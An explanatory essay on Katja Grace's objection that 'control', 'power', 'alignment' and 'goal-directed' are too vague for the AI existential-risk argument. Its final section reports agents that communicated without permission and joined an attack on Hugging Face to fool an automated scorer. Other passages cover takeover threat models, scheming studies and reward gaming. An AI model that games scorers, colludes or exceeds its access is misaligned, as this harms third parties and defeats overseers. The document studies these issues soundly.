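# Katja Grace's objection that the key concepts in the AI risk argument are vague

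## What Grace wrote and the argument it is aimed at

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. A common argument that artificial intelligence poses such a risk is roughly that people will build AI systems more capable than any human, that those systems will pursue goals, that the goals will be bad for us, and that we won't be able to stop the systems. In August 2022 the researcher Katja Grace published a list of sixteen objections to that argument. One of the shortest, headed "Key concepts are vague", is that words such as "control", "power" and "alignment with human values" may be too vague for the argument to rely on. Grace guessed that the problem could be fixed.

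Grace founded AI Impacts, a project that tries to answer large questions about the future of AI, usually through smaller questions that people can research. In a 2023 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she gave the example of studying how fast cotton gins improved, and whether Eli Whitney's was a leap over earlier ones, as evidence of how often technology advances suddenly. She was interested in the weak points of the case for AI risk before she wrote the post. Filan (2021), in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, introduced her as someone who worked on them and who surveyed AI researchers about when they expect superhuman AI.

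Grace said on the podcast that she had been trying for over a decade to understand what the arguments were, and felt it hadn't been clear enough why anyone should believe them. She wanted to write reference pages about them, and a blog post seemed a good way to try the livelier parts on readers first. This is why she made only modest claims for the list in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). These were arguments that had occurred to her, and she had not reviewed the literature. She used "gap" for a place where she didn't know what went in, though other people might have filled it in writings she hadn't read. The post appeared on the AI Impacts site on 31 August 2022, and in October on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk.

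### The basic argument

Grace began by outlining the argument she was objecting to, based on "countless conversations in the AI risk community" and some reading. Her outline, called "the basic argument" here, has three parts.

Part I is that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it will tend to bring about some outcome. (Grace uses "superhuman" to mean only somewhat more capable than the most capable human.) People will pay for goal-directed systems because it's easier to tell a machine what you want and let it find the means than to work a set of tools yourself. Training may also produce such systems unintentionally. A third reason comes from what are called coherence arguments. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples does worse by its own standards than an agent whose preferences are consistent, so a system with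 some goals may have reason to alter itself until it pursues them more consistently.

Part II is that the outcomes these systems want will probably be "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights". Acceptable goals look hard to find. We have no usable way to specify human goals for a machine, and goals close to ours may not be good enough, because most goals give their holder an incentive to control everything, and because human value may be "fragile". The standard illustration of fragility, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a set of values that lacks boredom. The best future by those values might be one perfect moment, endlessly repeated. Bad goals that are useful for a while are easy to find. A system that maximises a company's revenue could serve the company well until it had gathered enough influence to harm everybody else. Even if somebody found an acceptable goal, nobody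 knows how to give a powerful system a specific goal, and there are theoretical reasons to expect training to leave it with a different one.

Part III is that if most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, since the systems could take control of it from humans. They might do so quickly, through powerful new technology and clever strategy, or through a cycle of self-improvement called an intelligence explosion. Or they might do it gradually, because greater intelligence would bring them more power and resources than humans get on average. Only one of these has to be possible for the argument to work.

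Two of the three expressions in the vagueness entry come from this outline. "Control" appears in part II, as the incentive to control everything, and in part III, as control over the future. "Power" is what the machines accumulate on the gradual route. The third, "alignment with human values", isn't in the outline. It is the field's usual name for what, according to part II, we probably won't achieve.

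### The entry itself

The entry is five sentences long, with a short scenario attached. Grace gives control, power and alignment with human values as examples of concepts that seem vague. She says that control is somewhat hard to pin down and isn't zero-sum (one party can gain some without another losing the same amount), although the argument seems to assume that it is. She adds that people who work on AI safety seem to disagree about what exactly an "aligned" entity would be, but that she doesn't know the details. She guesses that further probing would resolve these issues "in a way that doesn't endanger the argument", then writes "but I don't know" and says that she won't go into it.

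Grace offers little support for the objection. She lists power without discussing it, and she gives no example for her most definite claim, the one about zero-sum control. She says that several important words seem vague, and her own bet was that the argument would survive a closer look at them. Anyone who cites the entry as showing that worry about AI rests on confusion is therefore crediting her with a claim she didn't make.

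Section A of the post disputes that superhuman AI will be goal-directed, section B that its goals will be bad, and section C that it could overpower humanity. The vagueness entry is the ninth and last in section C. That placement suits "control" and "power", though "alignment" has more to do with section B. The post ends with section D, which contains a single objection to the whole argument. If "AI system" is replaced with "corporation", the same reasoning seems to show that corporations will destroy us, which people don't generally believe.

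Grace also complains that "goal-directedness" is vague, in the entry that opens section A. That entry runs to more than a thousand words and argues that the sort of goal-directedness businesses will pay for may not be the sort that leads a machine to try to control the universe. Her objection to "control", "power" and "alignment" is a suspicion rather than a worked-out argument.

After each gap she adds a paragraph under a heading like "What it might look like if this gap matters", sketching a future where the objection turned out to be right. If AI systems mostly have short-term goals, for instance, the world fills up with helpful agents that have no incentive to scheme over the long term. If untrustworthiness holds AI back, jobs where trust matters go to some combination of humans and less goal-directed systems. She isn't forecasting any of this, but the sketches make an abstract objection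 concrete enough to compare with events.

In Grace's sketch for the vague concepts, "we realize that our concerns were confused" after further thought, and things go fine with AI in ways that seem obvious in retrospect. She compares this to the "population bomb" and some of her own youthful worries about sustainability. Unlike the other sketches, this one doesn't describe what the AI systems do. In one of the section A scenarios, incoherent AI systems never make themselves more coherent, and researchers can watch for that. The vagueness entry has nothing comparable to watch for, only a change of mind that comes with more thought or hindsight, so if this gap matters, we may find out late.

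### Her verdict, and what readers made of it

Grace concluded that enough of the uncertainties might resolve in dangerous directions for existential risk from AI to be "a reasonable concern", but she did not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. Around New Year 2023, van der Merwe and Stafforini interviewed her for their newsletter Future Matters, and she put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 7%, maybe 10%. She said she trusted herself less on this question than on ordinary forecasts because of the social pressure and the stakes. A few months later she told the podcast Hear This Idea that her last rough calculation had given a 19% chance of the world being destroyed, and that she might now go higher. It isn't clear why the figures differ so much. She also said there that none of her counterarguments was decisive, and that they were mostly reasons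 why things could turn out more or less bad.

Grace told van der Merwe and Stafforini that the argument needed to be "more quantitative in almost every part", including some measure of how strongly the various pressures push AI systems towards having goals. This complaint is connected to vagueness, because all of this seemed "kind of hazy" to her, which made it hard to know how to say anything quantitative about it. For example, nobody can measure how much control humans have lost without first settling what would count as control.

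The post got plenty of attention, but very little of it went to the vagueness entry. Neither interview discussed it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post also appeared as *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, commenters mostly discussed corporations and goal-directedness. One LessWrong commenter listed the entry, as "C9", among Grace's best points, but the list had eight items, half of everything in the post, and the commenter had only skimmed the post and found none of the eight devastating. The commenter accepted that the concepts are vague but didn't think this refuted anything by itself.

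A reader of the original AI Impacts page had a more interesting reply, asking how we will communicate these concepts to an AI, or measure what harm it can do, if they are vague. On this view, unclear concepts are a reason to worry more. That seems right about "alignment with human values", which somebody has to turn into something a machine can learn. It seems less convincing about "control" and "power". Someone making the argument needs those words to get from clever systems with bad goals to a future that humans have lost. If the words are too vague for that, AI may still be dangerous, but the basic argument hasn't shown it.

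### What she has said since

The post was meant to prepare for a reference page, which appeared in 2024 as AI Impacts' wiki page *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, with Grace as its primary author. The page gives a more careful version of the basic argument and describes it as "suggestive but not watertight". The claim in Part I is now that at least some superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed, whereas in the 2022 version it was that any given one was. The new version also explicitly assumes that nobody takes special action to reduce the risk.

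One of the page's seven counterarguments repeats that goal-directedness is "a vague and poorly understood concept", but none is about the vagueness of control, power or alignment. The first counterargument says that whether the argument succeeds is "a quantitative question, not an analytical one", which depends on how much badly motivated AI there is, how much smarter it is than everyone else, and so on. Taken literally, that excludes the 2022 entry, since whether a word is clear enough to reason with is surely an analytical question. But Grace and her co-authors don't explain how anyone resolved the earlier worry, and they label the page incomplete, so the omission is only weak evidence that she considered it resolved.

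*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) begins its list with a four-line version of the same argument. Two of the other nine arguments have "loss of control" in the title. In one, humans lose control because AI systems come to make most of the decisions, and in the other because events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices. Grace and Young don't object to either on the grounds that control is hard to pin down. They do object to vagueness in a different claim, that AI will have "large impacts". They come closest to the 2022 entry in responding to the first argument, where one counterargument is that there are many forms of power and an advantage in competence may not eventually beat all the others.

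By 2026 Grace was writing about the danger in plainer words. In April, Grace (2026) described in *AI* a coming glut of cognitive labour and a horde of "new guys", a "guy" being what the field calls an agent, someone who has their own goals and acts in the world to further them. She thinks neither would probably be an extinction risk alone, but most of the new thinking may end up controlled by guys whose values we don't know. This picture at least suggests something one could try to count. She had already proposed to Hear This Idea that, setting other resources aside for the moment, who takes over the world is largely a question of how much cognitive labour goes towards one set of goals relative to another. A share of the world's cognitive labour is more definite than "power", though it's debatable whether the two are the same.

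Two days after the "guys" post, Grace (2026) gave a new three-step argument in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*: we are going to make AI that does everything better than humans, make it into agents that do what they want, and fail to make them want the right things. Here she spells out how humans would lose power. They get resources and influence by earning salaries and investment income, forming alliances, persuading people and taking part in politics, and more capable agents would beat them at each of these. Unless some extremely powerful AI exterminates us first, she writes, we have "every reason to expect ruin" from this slower process.

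In 2022 Grace had written that she knew of no reason to think an advantage in intelligence would eventually win out over other advantages. Some of the change comes from a stronger premise, since AI that does everything better than humans is much more capable than AI that somewhat surpasses the most capable human. She doesn't discuss the change or the 2022 entry. In May, Grace (2026) recommended the journalist Ben Bradford's podcast version of her case in a post titled *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*. She said there that writing her own short account was a very high priority that she kept putting off.

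## How an unclear word can break an argument

Grace didn't explain how a vague word would damage the argument, but it could do so in several ways. The word may change its meaning between one premise and the next. It may keep its meaning but have no clear boundary, so nobody can tell whether the case in the conclusion falls under it. It may be a name that leads people to assume something nobody has shown. Or it may be clear but belong to a simplified picture that leaves out something important. People call words with any of these problems "vague", though only the missing boundary is vagueness in the strict sense, and the problems need different fixes.

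### Heaps

The missing boundary creates an ancient puzzle. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap. Repeating that step 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with this argument. In practice, a long run of small, plausible steps can take a word from a case where it clearly applies to one where it clearly doesn't.

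The term "goal-directed" could break the argument in this way because it covers a wide range of systems. Grace describes a range that begins with a thermostat, then one that also controls the windows, and ends with a system that will upgrade your house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. No single step looks like the one where the danger starts. She also points out that the forces pushing AI systems towards goal-directedness have a finite strength, and that disaster requires a certain degree of goal-directedness, but nobody has measured either. It's plausible that AI systems will become more goal-directed and that sufficiently goal-directed systems are dangerous, but we can't conclude that AI systems will become dangerous until somebody shows that these forces are strong enough to make them that goal-directed.

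Often, though, vagueness does no harm. Suppose a heavy lorry would break a certain bridge, and a heavy lorry is on its way. "Heavy" has no sharp boundary, but if the bridge fails at three tonnes and the lorry weighs forty, we don't need one. If both figures are around eight tonnes, we need to weigh the lorry. In general, a word can stay vague if the conclusion is true under every reasonable way of making the word exact. This test comes from a theory of vagueness called supervaluationism.

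The test works only if you read the disputed word in the same sense throughout. An argument equivocates when its first premise is true on one reading of the word and its second is true on another, but no single reading makes both true. Equivocation is easy to miss because each premise looks fine on its own.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made this objection to the usual case for AI risk, which they reduced to two premises. The first, the "singularity claim", is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. If both are true, a superintelligence might have goals that lead to human extinction, and nobody would be able to stop it. The review *Examining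 Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) named their paper as a rare example of rigorous scholarly opposition to the idea of existential risk from AI.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, it means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal.

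They then try each meaning in both places. If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people can ask whether their goals are worth having and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that other things are worth doing, and a machine much better than us at nearly everything should be able to do the same.

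If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout, the problem lies in the singularity claim instead. DeepMind's program AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but not dangerous, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, an improved version would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to pay for a bribe. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could reason so far beyond the game wouldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Any line between the thoughts it can and can't have seems arbitrary to them.

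In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the machine may well have the thought and carry on playing. He imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard of "better" at that moment is paperclips, and switching would mean fewer of them, so it doesn't switch. He allows for odd exceptions, in which a stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine changes its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> of them if it does. The paperclip maximiser would then give up its goal for the sake of paperclips. All of this reasoning is instrumental, and Häggström can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that isn't,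 so he sees no need for a second sense of the word.

The philosopher Leonard Dung makes much the same point more simply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, which is compatible with a link between intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about morality.

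A commenter on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum post summarising Müller and Cannon's paper, illustrated this with a thought experiment. Suppose you learn that every real person is in a secret prison, that the people around you are unconscious simulations, and that the prisoners will go free only if White wins a certain game of Go. You would still know what honour and promises are, but you would bribe Black to lose without hesitation.

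Häggström's argument is stronger than Müller and Cannon's. They are right that "intelligence" has two senses, but the argument for AI risk can use the general sense throughout, as long as a machine that can reconsider its goals might still keep them. Being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give you a reason to drop it. People are general intelligences if anything is, and some have reflected at length and kept appalling goals.

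Häggström's reply assumes that the machine has one fixed final goal. People don't obviously have one, and he attributes our habit of trying out different goals to confusion about what we want. If AI systems are confused in the same way, reflection might change their goals, and the direction of that change would matter a great deal. He also concedes that he would probably lose the argument if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He admits that his defence is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

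Some philosophers hold that a sincere moral judgement always motivates the person who makes it. Dung doesn't think this would help, even if it's true. A machine could still say that killing is wrong and then turn everybody into paperclips. That would only show that its judgement wasn't sincere, which Dung writes "is not comforting".

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because intelligence evolved to serve the needs of organisms and is "inherently value-laden". That may be true of animals, but the values in one animal's intelligence don't necessarily benefit others. Dung offers contrary evidence from machines, which engineers can train to excel at more or less any reward function, including a silly one. He leaves open whether this would still work for abilities as broad as a superintelligence's.

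A better charge of equivocation concerns the word "can". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a theoretical possibility and then use it as though it made hostile AI likely. Bostrom claims that any level of intelligence "could in principle" go with almost any goal. This rules out the idea that a clever machine is bound to be good, but it doesn't show that clever machines will probably be bad, which the basic argument requires. Häggström mostly avoids the mistake. He concludes only that the risk is above zero, and his own estimate of roughly 10% over the next hundred years rests on a separate book. Grace's outline avoids it too, because part II gives its own reasons for expecting bad goals.

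### Names that promise too much

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) worried about a different problem, the habit of giving parts of a program names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what they need to prove. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince themselves or anyone else that it understood something.

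*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes this passage and gives later examples. An IBM executive said the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. After programs outscored people on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name, headlines said computers were getting better than humans at reading.

A name like "goal" adds a premise to an argument without anyone stating it. Readers will supply what they know about creatures with goals, for instance that they persist and dislike interference. The extra premise could be true, but McDermott's complaint was that nobody had argued for it.

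Some people who work on AI safety say the same about their own field's vocabulary. They often cite the word "reward". In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust a system, so that it does more of some things and less of others. The word suggests a treat that the system will want and perhaps scheme to get, but this doesn't follow from how the number works. "Agent", "power-seeking" and "optimisation pressure" have similar overtones. The boldest critics claim that much of the case for an accidental AI catastrophe rests on word games.

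The natural reply is to follow McDermott's advice by replacing the unclear word and seeing how much of the argument is left. One argument is that a system trained on rewards might eventually overthrow human control in order to get more of them. Its defenders say the argument is just as strong if "reward" is replaced with "whatever led the training procedure to reinforce its behaviour". Critics answer that without the word "reward", there is less reason to think the system will end up pursuing this rather than something else.

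The rewritten argument still describes something that could happen, but it no longer sounds like the obvious outcome. So careful wording should probably lower some people's estimates of the risk. But the rewrite doesn't show that the case for risk depends on word choice, and Grace's outline doesn't use the word "reward".

The same problem affects how people describe experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. One preprint uses the word "pretending" 137 times. Pretending means keeping your own identity while acting out another, and the reviewers doubt that a model has an identity of its own to keep, since a prompt can put it in almost any role. Another paper reported that language models often know when someone is evaluating them, but its evidence was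 that the models could read transcripts and judge, better than chance, which ones came from evaluations. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to saying that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones.

They explicitly say they aren't dismissing the risk, and for some purposes the choice of verb hardly matters. A model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test is a problem whether or not it "knows" anything.

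Suggestive names can also make AI sound safer than it is, so clearer language won't necessarily make AI look less dangerous. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) discusses terms that have both a broad everyday sense and a narrow technical one. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people, but researchers usually work with something much narrower, such as a model that predicts which answers people will prefer. A company can use the everyday sense in public and fall back on the technical one when somebody objects, which LaCroix and colleagues call "glosslighting".

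### The population bomb

The "population bomb" in Grace's comparison comes from the title of a 1968 book by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, which opened with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. The world's population was then about 3.5 billion and growing by around 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years.

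The population did double, by about 2011, and it is now above 8 billion. But the famines of the 1970s killed a few million people, roughly a hundredth of what Ehrlich had forecast. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the average food supply rose from about 2,360 calories per person per day in the mid-1960s to about 2,800 in the late 1990s. Population growth has since fallen below 1% a year, and women now have a little over two children on average, down from about five in 1968.

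One reply to Grace is that Ehrlich's abstractions were mostly sound. Either the population would stop growing, or farmers would produce far more food, or there would be massive famines. His mistake was to assume that growth wouldn't slow and that farming wouldn't improve. If this reply is right, people who worry about AI can keep their concepts and just need to be careful with their assumptions.

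This defence of the words is right. People, calories and famine deaths can all be counted, which is how we know the forecast failed, so the population bomb is a poor example of vague concepts. Grace makes a different complaint about it, that there was a "compelling abstract argument" but reality didn't fit the abstractions well enough.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the reasoning. The three-way choice was safe because it ruled out so little, and it would have been just as true in 1868. All the alarm came from the rates. The 1970s went better than Ehrlich expected because food production grew, through new varieties of wheat and rice, more fertiliser and more irrigation. Slower population growth can't explain the difference, because the population still grew by about a fifth in that decade. Much of the growth in food production happened because governments and scientists feared famine.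 Ehrlich treated people as mouths to feed and gave too little weight to what they would do about the danger. Even if this counts as a wrong number, nobody could have found the right one without accounting for that response.

The obvious candidate for a response that the basic AI argument leaves out is special action, which AI Impacts' 2024 version assumes people won't take. If people do act, the argument could make a bad forecast even if its terms are perfectly clear.

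### Exact definitions and banned words

One remedy for a word with no clear boundary is to replace it with something exact, such as replacing "warm" with a temperature. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this "explication" in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, useful for stating general laws, and as simple as the other requirements allowed. The danger is that the new concept may be exact but too different from the old one. For example, a score from a model of people's preferences is exact, but a developer can raise it without making the system better in the sense people cared about.

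Another remedy is to stop using the word, as Eliezer Yudkowsky recommended in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). For example, two people might argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it. If they can't use the word "sound", one says that the tree makes the air vibrate and the other says that it causes no experience of hearing. These claims are compatible, so the two people no longer disagree.

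David Chalmers developed a similar idea into a test in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The two sides stop using the disputed term and look for a statement they still disagree about that is part of their original dispute. If there isn't one, the dispute was only about words. Chalmers thought that some concepts may be too basic for this test because there are no simpler words to replace them, and that the moral "ought" may be one of them. If it is, "alignment with human values" may be hard to restate in purely technical language.

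The test works well on Müller and Cannon's dispute with Häggström. Without the word "intelligence", the claim at issue is that people could build a machine that plans better than they do in nearly every area, can reconsider its aims, and still keeps an aim that would kill everyone. Häggström thinks this could happen, and Müller and Cannon doubt it. They disagree about how such a machine would behave, so a better definition of "intelligence" wouldn't settle the matter.

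### Why vagueness may not be reassuring

The reader who told Grace that unclear concepts are a reason to worry also wrote that AI can only be safe once the concepts are clear. That would follow if somebody had to state an aim before a machine could have it, but machines can learn from examples. Grace illustrates this with faces. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, much as somebody writing down human values from memory may leave out boredom. A system trained on photographs of faces almost never makes that kind of mistake.

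The same reader replied that values, unlike faces in a photograph, show up only indirectly, in behaviour that is full of errors and accidents. The reader added that it is much harder to test whether a machine has understood our values than whether it can recognise a face.

The point about testing seems the stronger of the two. Dung mentions video-game systems that found ways to collect rewards without playing as intended, in some cases by moving in circles indefinitely. Anyone watching could see the failure because they knew how the game was supposed to be played. People don't agree on what it would look like for a machine to get human values right, so it could get them badly wrong for some time before anyone was sure.

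## Whether "goal-directed" and "superhuman" keep one meaning

"Goal-directed" could change meaning between parts I and II of the basic argument. Grace suspects that markets, training and coherence arguments favour one kind of goal-directedness, while part II depends on another, "a zealous drive to control the universe".

### From thermostats to maximisers

One kind of goal-directed agent is clear enough: a utility maximiser, which always does whatever scores highest on one fixed ranking of outcomes, given its beliefs. Grace accepts that many such agents would want to control almost everything, since nearly anything could be of some use to them. If one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes, they could settle on red cubes but may still fight over the energy to make them. The exceptions are utility maximisers that are easily satisfied or care only about the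 near future.

No physical machine is a true utility maximiser, because the calculations would be impossibly long. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser, including people. Her spectrum from the thermostat to the mining empire ranks pseudo-agents by how closely they resemble a maximiser. She says humans might not be very far along it, but they are far enough to be alarming. She also doubts that one spectrum is enough, since a system's consistency and its tendency to make itself more consistent could vary separately.

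Weak pseudo-agents make an outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to get it or making themselves more consistent. Grace's example is a machine made of a huge number of if-then rules. If it's in the hallway, it moves north. If it's in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises its hands to its waist. With enough of these rules it could tidy a house reliably. But no part of it searches for ways to make the house tidier, so we shouldn't expect it to evict the residents, and it has no rule that leads it to rewrite its rules.

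Grace thinks buyers might prefer something near this end. Owners gain from a system that works out its own strategy, but if maximisers are hard to use without disaster, systems well short of that should cause enough milder trouble to put customers off. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects buyers to choose more agency than would be best for society, because some of the side effects harm people other than the buyer, but she sees no reason to expect a very high degree of it.

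Grace agrees that coherence arguments favour maximisers in particular, but thinks a muddled system may be bad at repairing itself. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers both to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and lowers them to the level of pears. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so it's as inconsistent as before. She guesses that such failures are rarer than real improvements.

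Invented figures show how much switching between the two senses could matter. Suppose 95% of superhuman systems are goal-directed in a weak sense that includes the tidying machine, and 30% of those have deadly goals. Then 28.5% of superhuman systems are goal-directed and have deadly goals. Now suppose only 30% are goal-directed in a strong sense, close to a maximiser, but 90% of those have deadly goals, which makes 27% of superhuman systems. Combining the 95% from the weak sense with the 90% from the strong sense gives 85.5%, which neither sense supports.

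Both of the legitimate answers are still above a quarter, and AI Impacts' 2024 version of the argument needs only some systems to be goal-directed. In this example, the equivocation makes the danger look three times as common as it is, but the danger exists without it. Real versions of the argument rarely include percentages, which makes the mistake harder to catch. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI is an exception, since he defines his premises and puts a probability on each.

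### An argument without maximisers

In October 2022 two researchers published a reply to Grace that doesn't rely on the concept of a maximiser. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective comes about. They expect such systems to represent their goals internally, but their argument doesn't depend on this. If an AI only suggests plans and people carry them out, the definition applies to the AI and the people together.

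This makes part I easy, because people want things done and will build systems that do them. Even the tidying machine counts. The danger then has to come from something else, which the two researchers say is the difficulty of the objective. They agree that an AI could drive a car without being dangerous. But if humanity currently can't achieve something, any system that reliably achieves it has to find new and strange routes "almost tautologically". They think most of those routes involve steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Safe routes should exist too, but we don't know how to build a system that keeps to them.

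Some objectives people will set, such as preventing all diseases, are hard in themselves, and others get harder through competition. An AI that places political advertisements extremely well might win an election without being dangerous, but once the other party has one too, winning takes a better AI. The two researchers accept Grace's point that people mostly won't build systems they know will turn out badly, but they worry that people won't notice things getting worse, or that safety methods will work up to some level of AI ability and then suddenly fail.

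The reply does remove the equivocation. "Goal-directed" keeps its weak meaning throughout, and a separate claim about hard objectives replaces the strong meaning in the argument. That claim seems too broad, because an objective can be out of reach for every human and still be safe to pursue. AlphaGo's superhuman play included moves that startled professionals, but it never had to acquire anything beyond the board. The worrying objectives are those, like ending disease, that may require a system to act on the world at large. Even then, the danger of most possible routes may not matter much if training has given the system a strong preference for the safe ones.

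The two researchers don't answer the vagueness objection separately. When Grace complains that nobody has measured the pressures or the danger level, they reply that they care about whether humanity ever reaches a safe state, not when. They suspect that any objective that would achieve this, such as preventing everyone else from building AI that destroys the world, is hard enough to be dangerous. They admit that this rests on "fuzzy intuitions" and don't provide the numbers Grace asked for.

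Another reply is that the first very capable systems may be pseudo-agents, but the ones to fear will have rewritten themselves many times. Such a system stops rewriting itself only when it sees nothing more to fix, so it must then look coherent to itself. Because it's smarter than us, it will look coherent to us too.

This works only for systems that look for faults in themselves. Grace's tidying machine also stays the same, but it does so because it has no rule for changing, and staying the same doesn't make it coherent. A cleverer system might stop changing because it can't detect its remaining faults, or because fixing them would take more effort than it's worth. The reply also includes the concession that if a large economy of pseudo-agents builds the next generation of AI, demand for trust and reliability may shape the new systems more than coherence does.

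### Attempts to measure it

More recent work tries to break goal-directedness into parts or quantify it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of things a system can do. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be very intelligent but have no affordances.

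Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. They warn that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, doing that, and reporting back. The October 2022 reply counts this combination of AI and people as goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues also observe that the leading companies increasingly focus on building agents. In one of Grace's sketches of a future where her objection was right, customers mostly wanted systems that turn one kind of input into another, as the image generator DALL-E turns text into pictures, but that now looks less likely.

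Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal that somebody gives it. Their score is

GD = (actual − random) / (full − random)

where "actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the result of acting at random, and "full" is what the model would achieve if it used all its relevant ability. A score of 1 means that it holds nothing back, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

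The tests used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one test, the model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could. Its measurements were slightly unreliable, so it needed to measure each block several times. The researchers estimated how tall the towers would be if the model fully used its ability by testing how accurately it measured a block when that was its only task. Suppose, again with invented figures, that random towers average 15 centimetres, full use of the model's ability would give 17.5, and its actual towers average 16.5. The model has then gained 1.5 centimetres over random towers out of a possible 2.5, for a score of 0.6.

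"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in spring 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model.

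Those models are now long out of date, and the score doesn't measure what Grace meant anyway. A thermostat uses all its capabilities to hold the temperature steady, so it would presumably score close to 1, although it's at the bottom of her spectrum. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, while Part II is mainly about unintended goals that a system acquires in training.

Other researchers have studied how closely models resemble maximisers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger language models show fewer circular preferences, and that a single utility function describes their choices more accurately. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) replies that real values should carry over to new cases, so fitting a function to a fixed set of answers isn't the true test. Its results on 100 "ladders" of systematically varied cases cast doubt on whether the models have coherent values at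 all. They also hint that small models may be more coherent than the larger models they learned from, which would be evidence against the idea that coherence grows with ability.

Perfectly consistent answers still wouldn't make a model dangerous. It could rank every possible outcome and never try to bring one about.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted

An incident in July 2026 is a harder test for these definitions because it involved agents that were acting, not just answering questions. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.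 A flaw in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. They did this despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

The agents looked for new ways to get a passing score, including one that went through another company's computers, so they weren't weak pseudo-agents. It's much less clear that they resembled maximisers. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. That makes good sense for an agent that wants the whole group to pass, but little sense for one that cares only about its own score, unless it expects something in return. Afterwards, an observer can find a ranking of outcomes that fits almost anything the agents did.

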